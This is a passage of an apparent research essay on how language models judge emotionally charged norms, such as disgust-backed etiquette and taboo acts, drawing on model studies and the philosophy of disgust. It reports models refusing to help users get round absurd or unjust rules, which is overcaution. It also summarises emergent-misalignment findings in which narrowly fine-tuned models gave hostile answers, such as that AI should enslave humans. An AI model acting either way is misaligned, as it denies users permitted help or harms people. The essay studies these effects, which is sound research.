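Kindness is also different from optimism. For Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, the test was whether models judge good and bad outcomes consistently. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail, and calculated:

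skew = *P*(success) − (100 − *P*(failure))

A model that gives a 60% chance of passing an exam and a 50% chance of failing it has a skew of +10, because a 50% chance of failing implies a 50% chance of passing, ten points lower than the model's estimate. Fourteen of the models had a positive skew, including Gemini 3 Flash at +5.1. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews.

Post-training reduced this skew in all five pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen family and increased it in all four from the Llama family. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, tuning reduced optimism from +14.6 to +9.0, while Li and colleagues found that it increased benevolence at the same size. Post-training can therefore increase benevolence while reducing optimism, so evidence that tuned models are "positive" in one sense can't explain why Gemini turns disgust into hope.

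The type of question also matters. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama found that all seven models rated a scenario's opportunities as more significant than its risks, but six became cautious when asked to recommend a course of action. A model might likewise play down a danger in one kind of text and emphasise it in another, such as the shoe report.

### Gains that feel bigger than losses

A study of how models rate winning and losing money gives a reason to look beyond post-training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. People doing the same task rate gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than losses. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which rated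 wins of up to £2 about four times as strongly as equal losses.

The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model and showed the same pattern, so post-training can't be the only cause. On a fitted curve, its average rating was +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. Dodds and colleagues found that positive words outnumber negative ones in human language, and Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may inherit the asymmetry from there. They treat the result as preliminary because they tested only one base model, with slightly different prompts, before its provider withdrew it.

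Cho and Koshiyama's results give little support to the idea that positive language makes models optimistic. If it did, we might expect more optimism in languages with more positive vocabulary, but the models' average skew varied by less than two points across six languages. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because a model trained on many languages could carry the same tendencies into all of them.

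The asymmetry also depends on how researchers ask. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models rate all the outcomes together, the asymmetry disappeared in one and reversed slightly in the other. It also largely disappeared when models chose between gambles. So a model that exaggerates the pleasure of winning £2 when it rates that outcome alone may not rely on that rating when it makes a decision.

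Taken at face value, ChatGPT's summaries suggest that training text favours bad news, while the base model's ratings suggest the opposite. Both could be true, since people may use more positive words overall but still choose bad events when they summarise a story. Only an audit of the training text could show whether positive or negative content is more common.

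## How models extend charged norms to new cases

A user asking a chatbot for advice may describe an act that no settled rule covers, so the model has to extend the norms it has learned. It needs to do this less often when summarising a story about someone spitting in the stew, because the people in the story have usually judged the act already. If the model extends emotionally charged norms further than others, those norms could dominate its advice even if they make up little of its training text.

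### Spitting with the host's permission

Psychologists distinguish moral violations, such as punching a boy in the face, from breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) uses both examples. People tend to think moral violations are more serious and would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Wearing a T-shirt at a funeral, by contrast, would be acceptable if the family had invited mourners to do so.

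In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Shaun Nichols tested whether people judge disgusting breaches of etiquette more like moral violations or ordinary breaches of convention. He described disgusting acts, such as a dinner guest spitting in his glass before drinking from it, and breaches of etiquette that were not disgusting. Participants said whether each act was acceptable, how bad it was, why it was bad, and whether it would be acceptable if the host had allowed it. They distinguished the disgusting acts from ordinary breaches in the same ways that people distinguish moral violations from them. They rated spitting as more serious than other bad manners and were less likely to excuse it if the host had allowed it. In a follow-up, people who were less easily disgusted gave the host's permission more weight.

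If a norm doesn't depend on the host's authority, people can apply it at tables where nobody has set any rules, so charged norms would apply to more situations than uncharged ones. However, a host who permits spitting can't stop the other guests from feeling sick, so participants may have been responding to the guests' discomfort rather than their own disgust. Some philosophers also doubt that moral and conventional judgments are two different kinds of judgment.

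Rottman and Kelemen (2012), who study how children acquire new rules about purity, point out that Nichols's theory implies a child should firmly moralise an unfamiliar act only when a norm and a feeling are both present. A language model gets the norm from text, along with other people's descriptions of the feeling. Researchers can test whether these descriptions are enough to have the same effect.

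### Do models separate morals from manners?

Delphi, an early model for judging everyday situations, extended charged norms to new cases badly. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021 after training it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave it 16 descriptions of odd but innocent behaviour, which people had rated 0.2 on average for wrongness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi classified 11 of them as wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad.

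Many later chat models rate oddity much less severely. Kirgis's survey of 21 models included similar items, such as someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. Models from four of the six companies gave these items an average rating of about 0. Those from Meta and xAI rated them at least as severely as people did.

Models, though, seem to use the same internal components to judge both kinds of norm. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases in which one phrase is better than the other by some standard. For example, comforting a crying child is morally better than mocking one, and greeting the host at a party is better manners than avoiding him. Five people rated which standard applied to each pair, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed. They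 studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

In each model, the researchers had picked out ten attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, that strongly affected moral verdicts. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and recorded how far the verdict moved. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90.

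The models could still tell the standards apart. When they completed the phrase "is a matter of", each model ranked the raters' standard first 81% to 92% of the time. But this distinction had little effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models that Liga and colleagues tested, interfering with the internal representation of the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. However, adding a direction for a moral foundation, as Yu and colleagues did, can shift a model's answers.

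Shared components could cause a model's judgment of one kind of badness to affect its judgment of another. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good, and compares moral with grammatical quality, which people mostly judge separately. When the researchers added at least four errors to a sentence about choosing television over an optional work event, people's grammar rating fell from 8.76 to −7.07, while their morality rating fell only from 0.59 to −0.75. A model that confuses moral with grammatical quality might also confuse disgust with wrongness, but the study's results on grammatical errors can't establish that.

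Neither Kirgis nor Liga and colleagues compared disgusting manners with merely impolite ones. They also didn't ask whether an act would still be wrong if the host allowed it. The answer would show whether a model treats the rule against spitting as more than a house rule.

### Three things a model could learn

Suppose a man pays a laboratory to grow a small piece of meat from his own cells and eats it alone at home. Few people have written about exactly this act, so a model has to extend something it learned from other cases. It could have learned at least three things from charged examples.

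The model might have learned a list of taboos that includes "Don't eat human flesh." It would then condemn the man because his meal resembles cannibalism, however calmly the user described it. It would not condemn an act that resembles nothing on the list, even if the act disgusted most people.

Alternatively, the model might have learned to associate negative emotional wording with wrongness. Its verdict would then depend on how the act is described. It might accept eating a "cultured tissue product" but condemn eating a "revolting lump of his own flesh", even though both phrases describe the same meal.

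The model might instead have learned the reasons behind the rule. People object to cannibalism because it usually involves killing someone, using a body without consent, or spreading disease. None of these applies to the man's meal if the meat is sterile, so the model would label it acceptable. The model would label the meal wrong if the laboratory had used a stranger's cells without asking.

| Case | List of taboos | Emotional wording | Reasons |
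|---|---|---|---|
| The man's own cells, in a calm description | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The man's own cells, in a disgusted description | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Soup from a new, sterile bedpan, in a disgusted description | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A stranger's cells without consent, in a calm description | Wrong | Wrongly acceptable | Wrong |

A model probably uses some mixture of the three, and the mixture could differ between models. But the three explanations make different enough predictions for researchers to estimate how much each contributes. The emotional-wording explanation is the most worrying for advice, because a user could change the model's verdict just by sounding upset.

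### Eating the family dog

Moral psychologists have a set of stories similar to the case of the man and his meat. They wanted acts that would offend people without hurting anyone. In one story, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family cook and eat the dog.

Fraser and colleagues gave five of these stories to Delphi and expected lenient judgments, because its questionnaire answers gave most weight to personal autonomy and people with that outlook seldom condemn such acts. Delphi judged the acts in all five stories to be wrong. It may have learned specific taboos, or it may judge anything unusual negatively, since it does the same for ketchup on salad.

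*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on taboo acts of the same kind. The models judged them much as people do, but slightly more leniently. How wrong they judged an act to be depended on how much it would bother someone rather than on how much harm they attributed to it. This counts against the models reasoning only from harm. It is equally consistent with their having learned a list of taboos or an emotional association, because the acts that bother people most are also the most likely to be taboo.

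When GPT-5 acted as an agent, it consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped users carry them out. It refused every time in a comparison case where the user openly meant harm. So even if charged norms shape what a model calls wrong, what it helps with may depend on something closer to harm.

Researchers also dispute whether people regard the acts as harmless. In the first of three experiments in Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, participants presumed that the acts harmed others even when the description said they didn't. Anger predicted this presumption, but disgust did not. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* similarly challenges the best-known story of the set, which is about incest between siblings and was written to be free of harm. Readers who don't believe a story's assurances may have a reason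 for condemning the act. A model could have learned the same presumption of harm from text, in which case a verdict that looked like a taboo would partly be a guess about consequences.

One comparison by Liga and colleagues avoids this problem by changing who is harmed and keeping nearly everything else the same. In one of the 23 pairs, a driver fails to fasten either a child's seatbelt or their own. Across 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged the version that endangered others more severely in 11 and less severely in none. Both versions use equally calm language, so emotional wording can't explain the difference. Who is harmed seems to have some effect on the models' judgments, at least when the risk is plain.

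### Adding an emotion to the same act

The most direct test of emotional wording is Saim and Jiang's *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026). They took 4,678 situations from Social Chemistry 101, all originally from the forum r/AmItheAsshole and involving norms on which people disagree. For each situation, GPT-5.1 wrote one version with a positive emotion and one with a negative one, without explaining why the narrator felt it. For example, "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" and "Feeling sadness, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet".

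Seven models rated all three versions separately, from 1 for a clear moral violation to 7 for something entirely acceptable or praiseworthy.

| Model | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
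| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The smallest Qwen model behaved roughly as the emotional-wording explanation predicts, rating the positive and negative versions of the same act more than two points apart. The gap was about a third of a point for GPT-5.1 and almost zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Two models gave slightly higher ratings with negative emotions. More capable models therefore seem less easily swayed, although large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.1's rating changes for the negative versions, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.79.

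A few emotions had the opposite effect of what their tone suggests. Remorse raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and relief lowered them. A model that only added up positive and negative words would not produce this pattern. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models treat remorse as a sign that the narrator accepts having done wrong, and relief as a sign that the narrator expected trouble. Anger and disgust, the emotions that matter most for charged norms, strongly lowered the ratings.

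In this experiment, however, the person doing the act feels the disgust, whereas charged norms involve a witness who is disgusted by someone else. Some of the sentences also began with "Out of" and the emotion, which makes the emotion the narrator's motive. It is reasonable to think worse of someone who disowns a relative out of disgust than of someone who does it out of fear, so part of the change may reflect a real difference between the acts.

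Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the situations. The average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion added and 4.07 with a negative one. Four raters are too few to establish Saim and Jiang's conclusion that people don't share the models' bias. One rater scored the situations 0.85 points higher when a negative emotion was added, and without that person the average change would be only 0.04. Another scored them 0.26 points lower, a larger drop than GPT-5.1's. The comparison does suggest that the two eight-billion-parameter models react more strongly than people, at least to positive emotions.

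Emotional wording can also outweigh the facts that make a claim reasonable. In a second test, the models rated claims such as "I am justified in expecting my boyfriend take me to dinner", followed by a good reason ("it's my birthday") or a bad one ("I cheated on him"). With a negative emotion added, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's low rate makes it unlikely that emotional wording alone determines the verdicts of stronger models, and the study's models are already behind the best available.

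### How far narrow training spreads

Other experiments change the model's training instead of the prompt and test how far the effect spreads. This matters because a developer who retrains a model on a few charged cases may alter its behaviour in many others.

The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples did not discuss morality. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

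In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause hostility. The model seems to have generalized the bad intent that the first set of examples implied. This resembles learning from reasons, since the same act had different effects depending on why the assistant did it.

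Later studies found that the effect doesn't depend on code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. OpenAI researchers traced it largely to internal features associated with a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could reverse it. Results from Liga and colleagues may help explain why such spreading is possible. In each of 14 models, they took a direction that separates good from bad conduct on non-moral norms and added it to the model's internal activity. This also shifted the moral verdicts of all 14 models.

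An informal experiment came closer to testing disgust. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes training a GPT model on harmless answers about excrement. The model then gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions. The experiment was small, and a chatbot that keeps bringing up excrement is also ignoring what its users want, so the model may have learned to be a bad assistant rather than to connect disgust with harm.

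### Changing the text and giving reasons

Developers can also change a model's pretraining data. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. Attempts to obtain harmful answers from their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model with standard pretraining. They combined several changes, so the improvement can't all be credited to the moral lessons.

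In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI behavior to the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. More documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while more about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank after post-training but didn't disappear. Extra text on a subject can therefore change how a model acts as well as what it knows, which makes it more plausible that a corpus full of disgusted condemnation would have some effect on the advice a model gives.

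Training on reasons should help a model recognise when a rule doesn't apply. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI taught models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason from those policies before answering. The models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers. They also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas models that had only become stricter would have refused more.

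Many models still follow rules whose justification has failed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes 1,290 cases covering rules from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, schools and workplaces, and reports that models refuse to help users get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Few people feel disgusted when a tenant breaks an absurd rule in a lease. If models defend such rules, they can extend a norm too far even when it has no emotional backing.

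*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines situations in which obeying a rule would hurt someone, and finds that when models show restraint, they tend to follow the rule rather than protect the person. Llama 3.1 was a partial exception, putting 85% of its probability on breaking the rule when it did not deliberate. When it did deliberate, about seven percentage points moved to the neutral option of contacting the person who could give approval, and the probability of following the rule fell slightly.

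Models can at least discuss taboos without simply enforcing them. In a small test of three Claude models and two from OpenAI, the models could often name current taboos that might deserve questioning, despite their training to be harmless. *Token and Taboo*, the post that reports the test, notes that the models could have memorised the answers, and that listing taboos is different from working out which ones are irrational.

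These training experiments changed the assistant's conduct, the amount of harmful text, the stories about AI or the explanation of a policy. None varied the emotion attached to a norm. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers would have to teach two models the same unfamiliar rule, one with text by disgusted writers and the other with text by calm writers, keeping the amount of text and the reasons for the rule the same. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is unknown whether disgust in the training text makes a model apply a rule more widely.

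## Whether emotional backing counts against a norm

If charged norms made up a larger share of a model's norms than of people's, that would be a fault only if the extra norms were bad or the balance between norms was wrong. A model may be better for having extra norms against torturing animals and humiliating children. But the balance can be wrong even when every norm is sound. A model gives two good rules the wrong weights if it condemns spitting in the stew more severely than a landlord's failure to test the smoke alarms.

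The worry about charged norms would be stronger if the emotion behind a norm were itself a reason to distrust it. One could argue for this with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it.

### The debunking argument

1. The norm is common because violations of it are memorable.
2. Whether violations are memorable does not depend on whether the norm is right.
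3. The norm would therefore be about as common if it were wrong.
4. So the fact that it is common is no evidence that it is right.

Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show that the norm is wrong. It removes one piece of evidence for the norm and adds none against it. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

odds that a common norm is right = odds before × P(common if right) / P(common if wrong)

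Suppose someone thinks that a norm is as likely to be right as wrong, and that right norms are twice as likely as wrong ones to become common. Learning that the norm is common raises their confidence in it from 50% to 67%. If they then learn that it is common only because it is memorable, its being common is no longer evidence that it is right, and their confidence returns to 50%. It would fall below 50% only if wrong norms were more memorable than right ones. None of this affects other evidence for the norm, such as the fact that saliva spreads disease.

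The first step is probably too strong for most norms. Rules against disgusting table manners may have survived partly because they promoted health and self-control, in which case their survival could still be some evidence in their favour.

The debunking argument also applies to norms that stir no emotion. The deadline for filing taxes appears often in text because tax offices publish it every year, which is no evidence that the date is a good one. The argument therefore gives developers a reason not to treat any norm's frequency as a sign that it is right, but no reason to prefer unemotional norms to charged ones. To justify that preference, they would need to show that the emotion behind a norm is a bad guide to whether the norm is right.

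### Is disgust a guide to wrongdoing?

The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks that disgust can be a very good guide. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, called for a ban on cloning humans. He thinks our horror at acts such as father-daughter incest, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder would not be suspect even if nobody could give an argument that fully accounts for it. He grants that revulsion is not an argument, but in crucial cases he considers it "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He therefore places the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a widespread revulsion.

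In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) replies that most of the acts on Kass's list harm someone who has not consented. We can condemn rape and murder without consulting our disgust. Mutilating a corpse is a harder case, but she thinks it calls for argument rather than trust in repugnance.

Her deeper objection is that disgust concerns contamination, which often has little to do with harm. She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people refused soup from a sterile bedpan and fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew both were safe. Many also objected to swallowing a cockroach sealed in a capsule that would pass through them undigested. Because mere association can provoke disgust, propagandists can direct it at harmless people, as the Nazis did by comparing Jews to maggots. People may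 also feel no disgust at real wrongs such as greed and unscrupulous business practices, which can attract admiration instead.

Daniel Kelly adds an argument from evolution in his book *Yuck!* (2011), which Alexandra Plakias (2018) discusses in *The Response Model of Moral Disgust*. Disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, and only later came to help enforce social norms. It produces many false alarms because refusing good food does little harm, while eating contaminated food can kill. Kelly concludes that people should give disgust no weight when they decide whether something is wrong.

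Some defenders of disgust want to turn it against cruelty or racism. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that progressives should use it instead of leaving it to conservatives. Kelly and Morar (2014), in *Against the Yuck Factor*, answer that disgust is too hard to confine to its intended targets, because people extend it to whatever its object has touched. Nussbaum objects that disgust attaches to the offender as well as the offence, so that someone disgusted by a racist wants him out of sight, while someone angry at him might want him to change.

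Plakias defends a more limited role for disgust. She replies to the critics that guilt, anger and moral conviction have also led people to do terrible things, so a bad record can't be a reason to single out disgust for rejection. She also thinks both sides are wrong to treat disgust as evidence. On her account, people first judge that someone has broken a norm, and their disgust then helps stop the violation from spreading.

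Disgust can help keep a norm in force because people copy one another. When someone drops litter or jumps a queue, onlookers may conclude that the rule no longer applies. An onlooker who feels disgust is less likely to copy the offender, and by showing it, the onlooker punishes the offender and signals to others that the rule still holds. Plakias considers disgust a fitting response when someone breaks a norm that the disgusted person endorses and others are liable to copy the violation. She excludes disgust at homosexuality, because sexual orientation does not spread from person to person.

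In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Robert William Fischer objects that most behaviour people disapprove of is contagious to some degree, but only a little of it disgusts them. He prefers to treat disgust as a rule of thumb that can point to wrongdoing. Plakias answers that the law already keeps many violations from spreading, so disgust is most fitting where nobody enforces the rule.

### Two norms that disgust has supported

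Disgust has supported both the rule against spitting in a shared dish, which seems right, and the rule against interracial marriage, which was plainly wrong. A good account of disgust should distinguish between these rules.

Kass's view supports the rule about spitting, but the rule about marriage is a problem for it. If widespread revulsion is evidence of wrongdoing, it was evidence against mixed marriages when many people found them revolting. Nussbaum argues that Kass must either accept that conclusion or find a way to distinguish wise revulsion from unwise revulsion. If he finds one, we should judge norms by that test rather than by how revolted people are.

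Nussbaum's view implies that the two norms should be treated differently. Spitting in the dish can make other diners ill, and it forces them into contact with something revolting, which she accepts can be a harm in itself. Her example is a group of American prisoners who won a court case over overflowing toilets. A mixed marriage harms no one, and people who are disgusted by it are mostly imagining what others do in private. She thinks this kind of disgust should probably never be the basis for a law. But she is writing about the law, and people may reasonably ask for less justification for calling something bad manners.

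Kelly's view gives the same answers, provided that reasons such as hygiene support the rule about spitting. Plakias's view does not clearly separate the two rules. A segregationist endorses the rule against mixed marriage, and couples who marry openly may encourage others to do the same, so the case could meet both of her conditions. She can accept this result because she distinguishes a fitting response from a morally good one. But her account then explains how disgust protects norms without explaining which norms deserve protection.

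The second step of the debunking argument therefore looks fairly secure for disgust, except where disgust tracks disease or the distress of people present. A norm backed only by disgust needs other support, and its popularity can't provide much.

### Why outrage is different

Anger is usually a response to a wrong, so people can argue about whether it is justified. Nussbaum points out that we can change an angry person's mind by showing that nobody was hurt, that someone else was responsible, or that the act was self-defence. We have much less to say to someone who does not find bats disgusting. Kelly and Morar cite research in which moral anger, unlike moral disgust, depended on whether an act was intentional.

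The debunking argument is weaker for norms that spread through outrage, such as the norm against beating a child. People remember such a beating partly because it hurt someone who couldn't fight back, which is also why it was wrong. Suppose that 60% of right norms and 40% of wrong ones become common by provoking outrage. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1.5, so learning that a norm is common should raise a person's confidence that it is right from 50% to 60%. This is weak evidence, but if the debunking argument were correct, there would be none.

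Outrage can also support a bad norm. In 1992, Colorado voters approved Amendment 2, which barred the state from protecting gay people against discrimination. Nussbaum describes campaign pamphlets that accused gay men of eating faeces and drinking blood. When supporters later defended the measure in court, they talked instead about "special rights" and dangers to society. The complaint about special rights appealed to indignation rather than disgust, but it supported the same measure. Unlike the appeal to disgust, it rested on a claim that a court can examine, namely that protection against discrimination is a special right.

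People can also be outraged by trivial things or fail to be outraged by serious ones. Nussbaum notes that the Roman philosopher Seneca was angry when a host gave him a poor seat at dinner, while slavery did not seem wrong to most of the people who practised it. A corpus full of outrage could therefore contain too much about minor slights and too little about wrongs that angered few of the people who wrote. If so, developers who only reduced the outrage would not fix the second problem, and could make it worse by removing the few angry protests against those wrongs.

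### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

Much of the dispute over disgust assumes that it influences moral judgment, but the experimental evidence for this is weak. In an early experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". Participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained that word. Other researchers used dirty desks, revolting film clips and fart spray to induce disgust.

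In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. They measured the effect in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Studies included | Effect on harshness (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
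| Published, corrected for probable missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen disgusted participant judged more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53% of the time. Landy and Goodwin consider even 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

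Some of the researchers behind the original experiments, including Schnall and Haidt, disagreed in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*, and Landy and Goodwin replied in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The meta-analysis did find a somewhat stronger effect for disgusting tastes and smells, so disgust may matter under some conditions. However, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, found no direct effect in two samples totaling 1,412 people. An earlier study had suggested that the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their bodily states, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign of this either.

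People who are easily disgusted do tend to judge moral wrongs more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, report an average correlation of 0.23 from data on 72,443 people, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the variation in harshness. The correlation doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more breaches of hygiene and so feel disgusted more often, or that political conservatism may contribute to both.

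All the experiments in the meta-analysis induced disgust that had nothing to do with the act people were judging. Plakias compares this to someone who judges a crime more harshly because their baseball team has lost. That would be unreasonable, but it wouldn't show that anger at the crime itself is a bad reason to condemn it. Similarly, experiments that use a fart spray provide little evidence about norms against acts that are themselves disgusting.

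Studies of disgust at the act itself are more relevant, and they also suggest that disgust plays a limited role. In one study described by Landy and Goodwin, people judged a guest who spat into a napkin at a dinner party. Their judgments of how wrong this was depended more on whether they believed it affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it. In another study, a character had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. People's views on what the character should do depended mainly on which choice they thought would cause less harm.

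If disgust has little influence on moral judgment, Kass can't easily treat it as a source of moral knowledge, and critics have less reason to fear that it distorts people's verdicts. This is less of a problem for Plakias's account, because she thinks the judgment comes before the disgust. It hardly affects the debunking argument, which depends on what people remember and repeat.

### Three targets for a model's values

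Whether a model has too many charged norms, or gives them too much weight, depends on what its developers want it to match. That could be the mix of norms in text, the mix people hold, or the mix people would keep after reflection.

**The mix in text.** If charged norms make up 30% of the norm mentions in a corpus, a model that gave them a 30% share would meet this target. One advantage is that developers don't have to decide which norms are good. But they have already influenced the mix by choosing which pages to keep, and a different quality filter would produce a different target. The debunking argument also applies fully here, because this target bases a norm's authority on its frequency. A norm would gain influence whenever people wrote about it more, even if nobody new came to accept it.

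Developers could instead survey a representative sample of people and match the model's mix of norms to the mix people hold. If charged norms made up 20% of the norms people held, the model's share should fall from 30% to 20%. This would correct for the extra attention that shocking violations get in writing, and it would include the views of people who rarely post anything. It also has some democratic appeal, since no small group would choose the norms.

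But developers would have to decide whom to survey, and people in different countries hold different norms. A majority can also be wrong. A survey in the United States in the 1950s would have given a lot of weight to the rule against interracial marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a community's prevailing norms can be more or less fair, and that people can criticise and change them. A survey records norms while people are still criticising them. If disgust helped a norm gain acceptance, the survey results would also preserve that advantage.

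**The mix people would keep after reflection.** By this standard, a norm counts if people would still accept it once they knew the relevant facts, had heard from those it restricts, and understood how it became common. They would weigh the debunking argument along with other considerations. The British judge Patrick Devlin proposed a crude version of this test in 1959, when he argued that society could outlaw conduct that provoked intense disgust. Nussbaum reads him as saying that people should notice their disgust and then calmly ask whether it is right. Devlin applied the test to homosexuality and had no objection in principle to banning it, which shows that calm alone isn't enough. He also relied on false beliefs about gay people, whom he described as addicts.

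People who reflected more carefully would keep the rule against spitting but reject the rule against mixed marriage. The case of the man who eats meat grown from his own cells is less clear. Some people would drop their objection on learning that nobody was harmed, while others might decide that eating human flesh disrespects the human body. Reflection also need not reduce the overall share of emotionally charged norms. People who learned more about how farm animals live might become angrier about cruelty and want the model to give it more weight.

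The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what everyone would think after ideal reflection. Developers would have to estimate it, perhaps from small groups who discuss cases, and their choice of participants and information could affect the outcome. People might also still disagree however long they talked. Kass would add that a process built on giving reasons will discard norms whose value people feel but can't explain. That is a real loss if such norms are sometimes wise, though the history of disgust gives little reason to assume that they usually are.

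The three targets would often coincide. Writers, survey respondents and people who had thought hard about it would all reject spitting in someone's soup. Where the targets differ, a model may need to use more than one. For example, if it advises someone whose parents object to a mixed marriage, it should explain the parents' feelings accurately without treating their disgust as a reason to call off the wedding.
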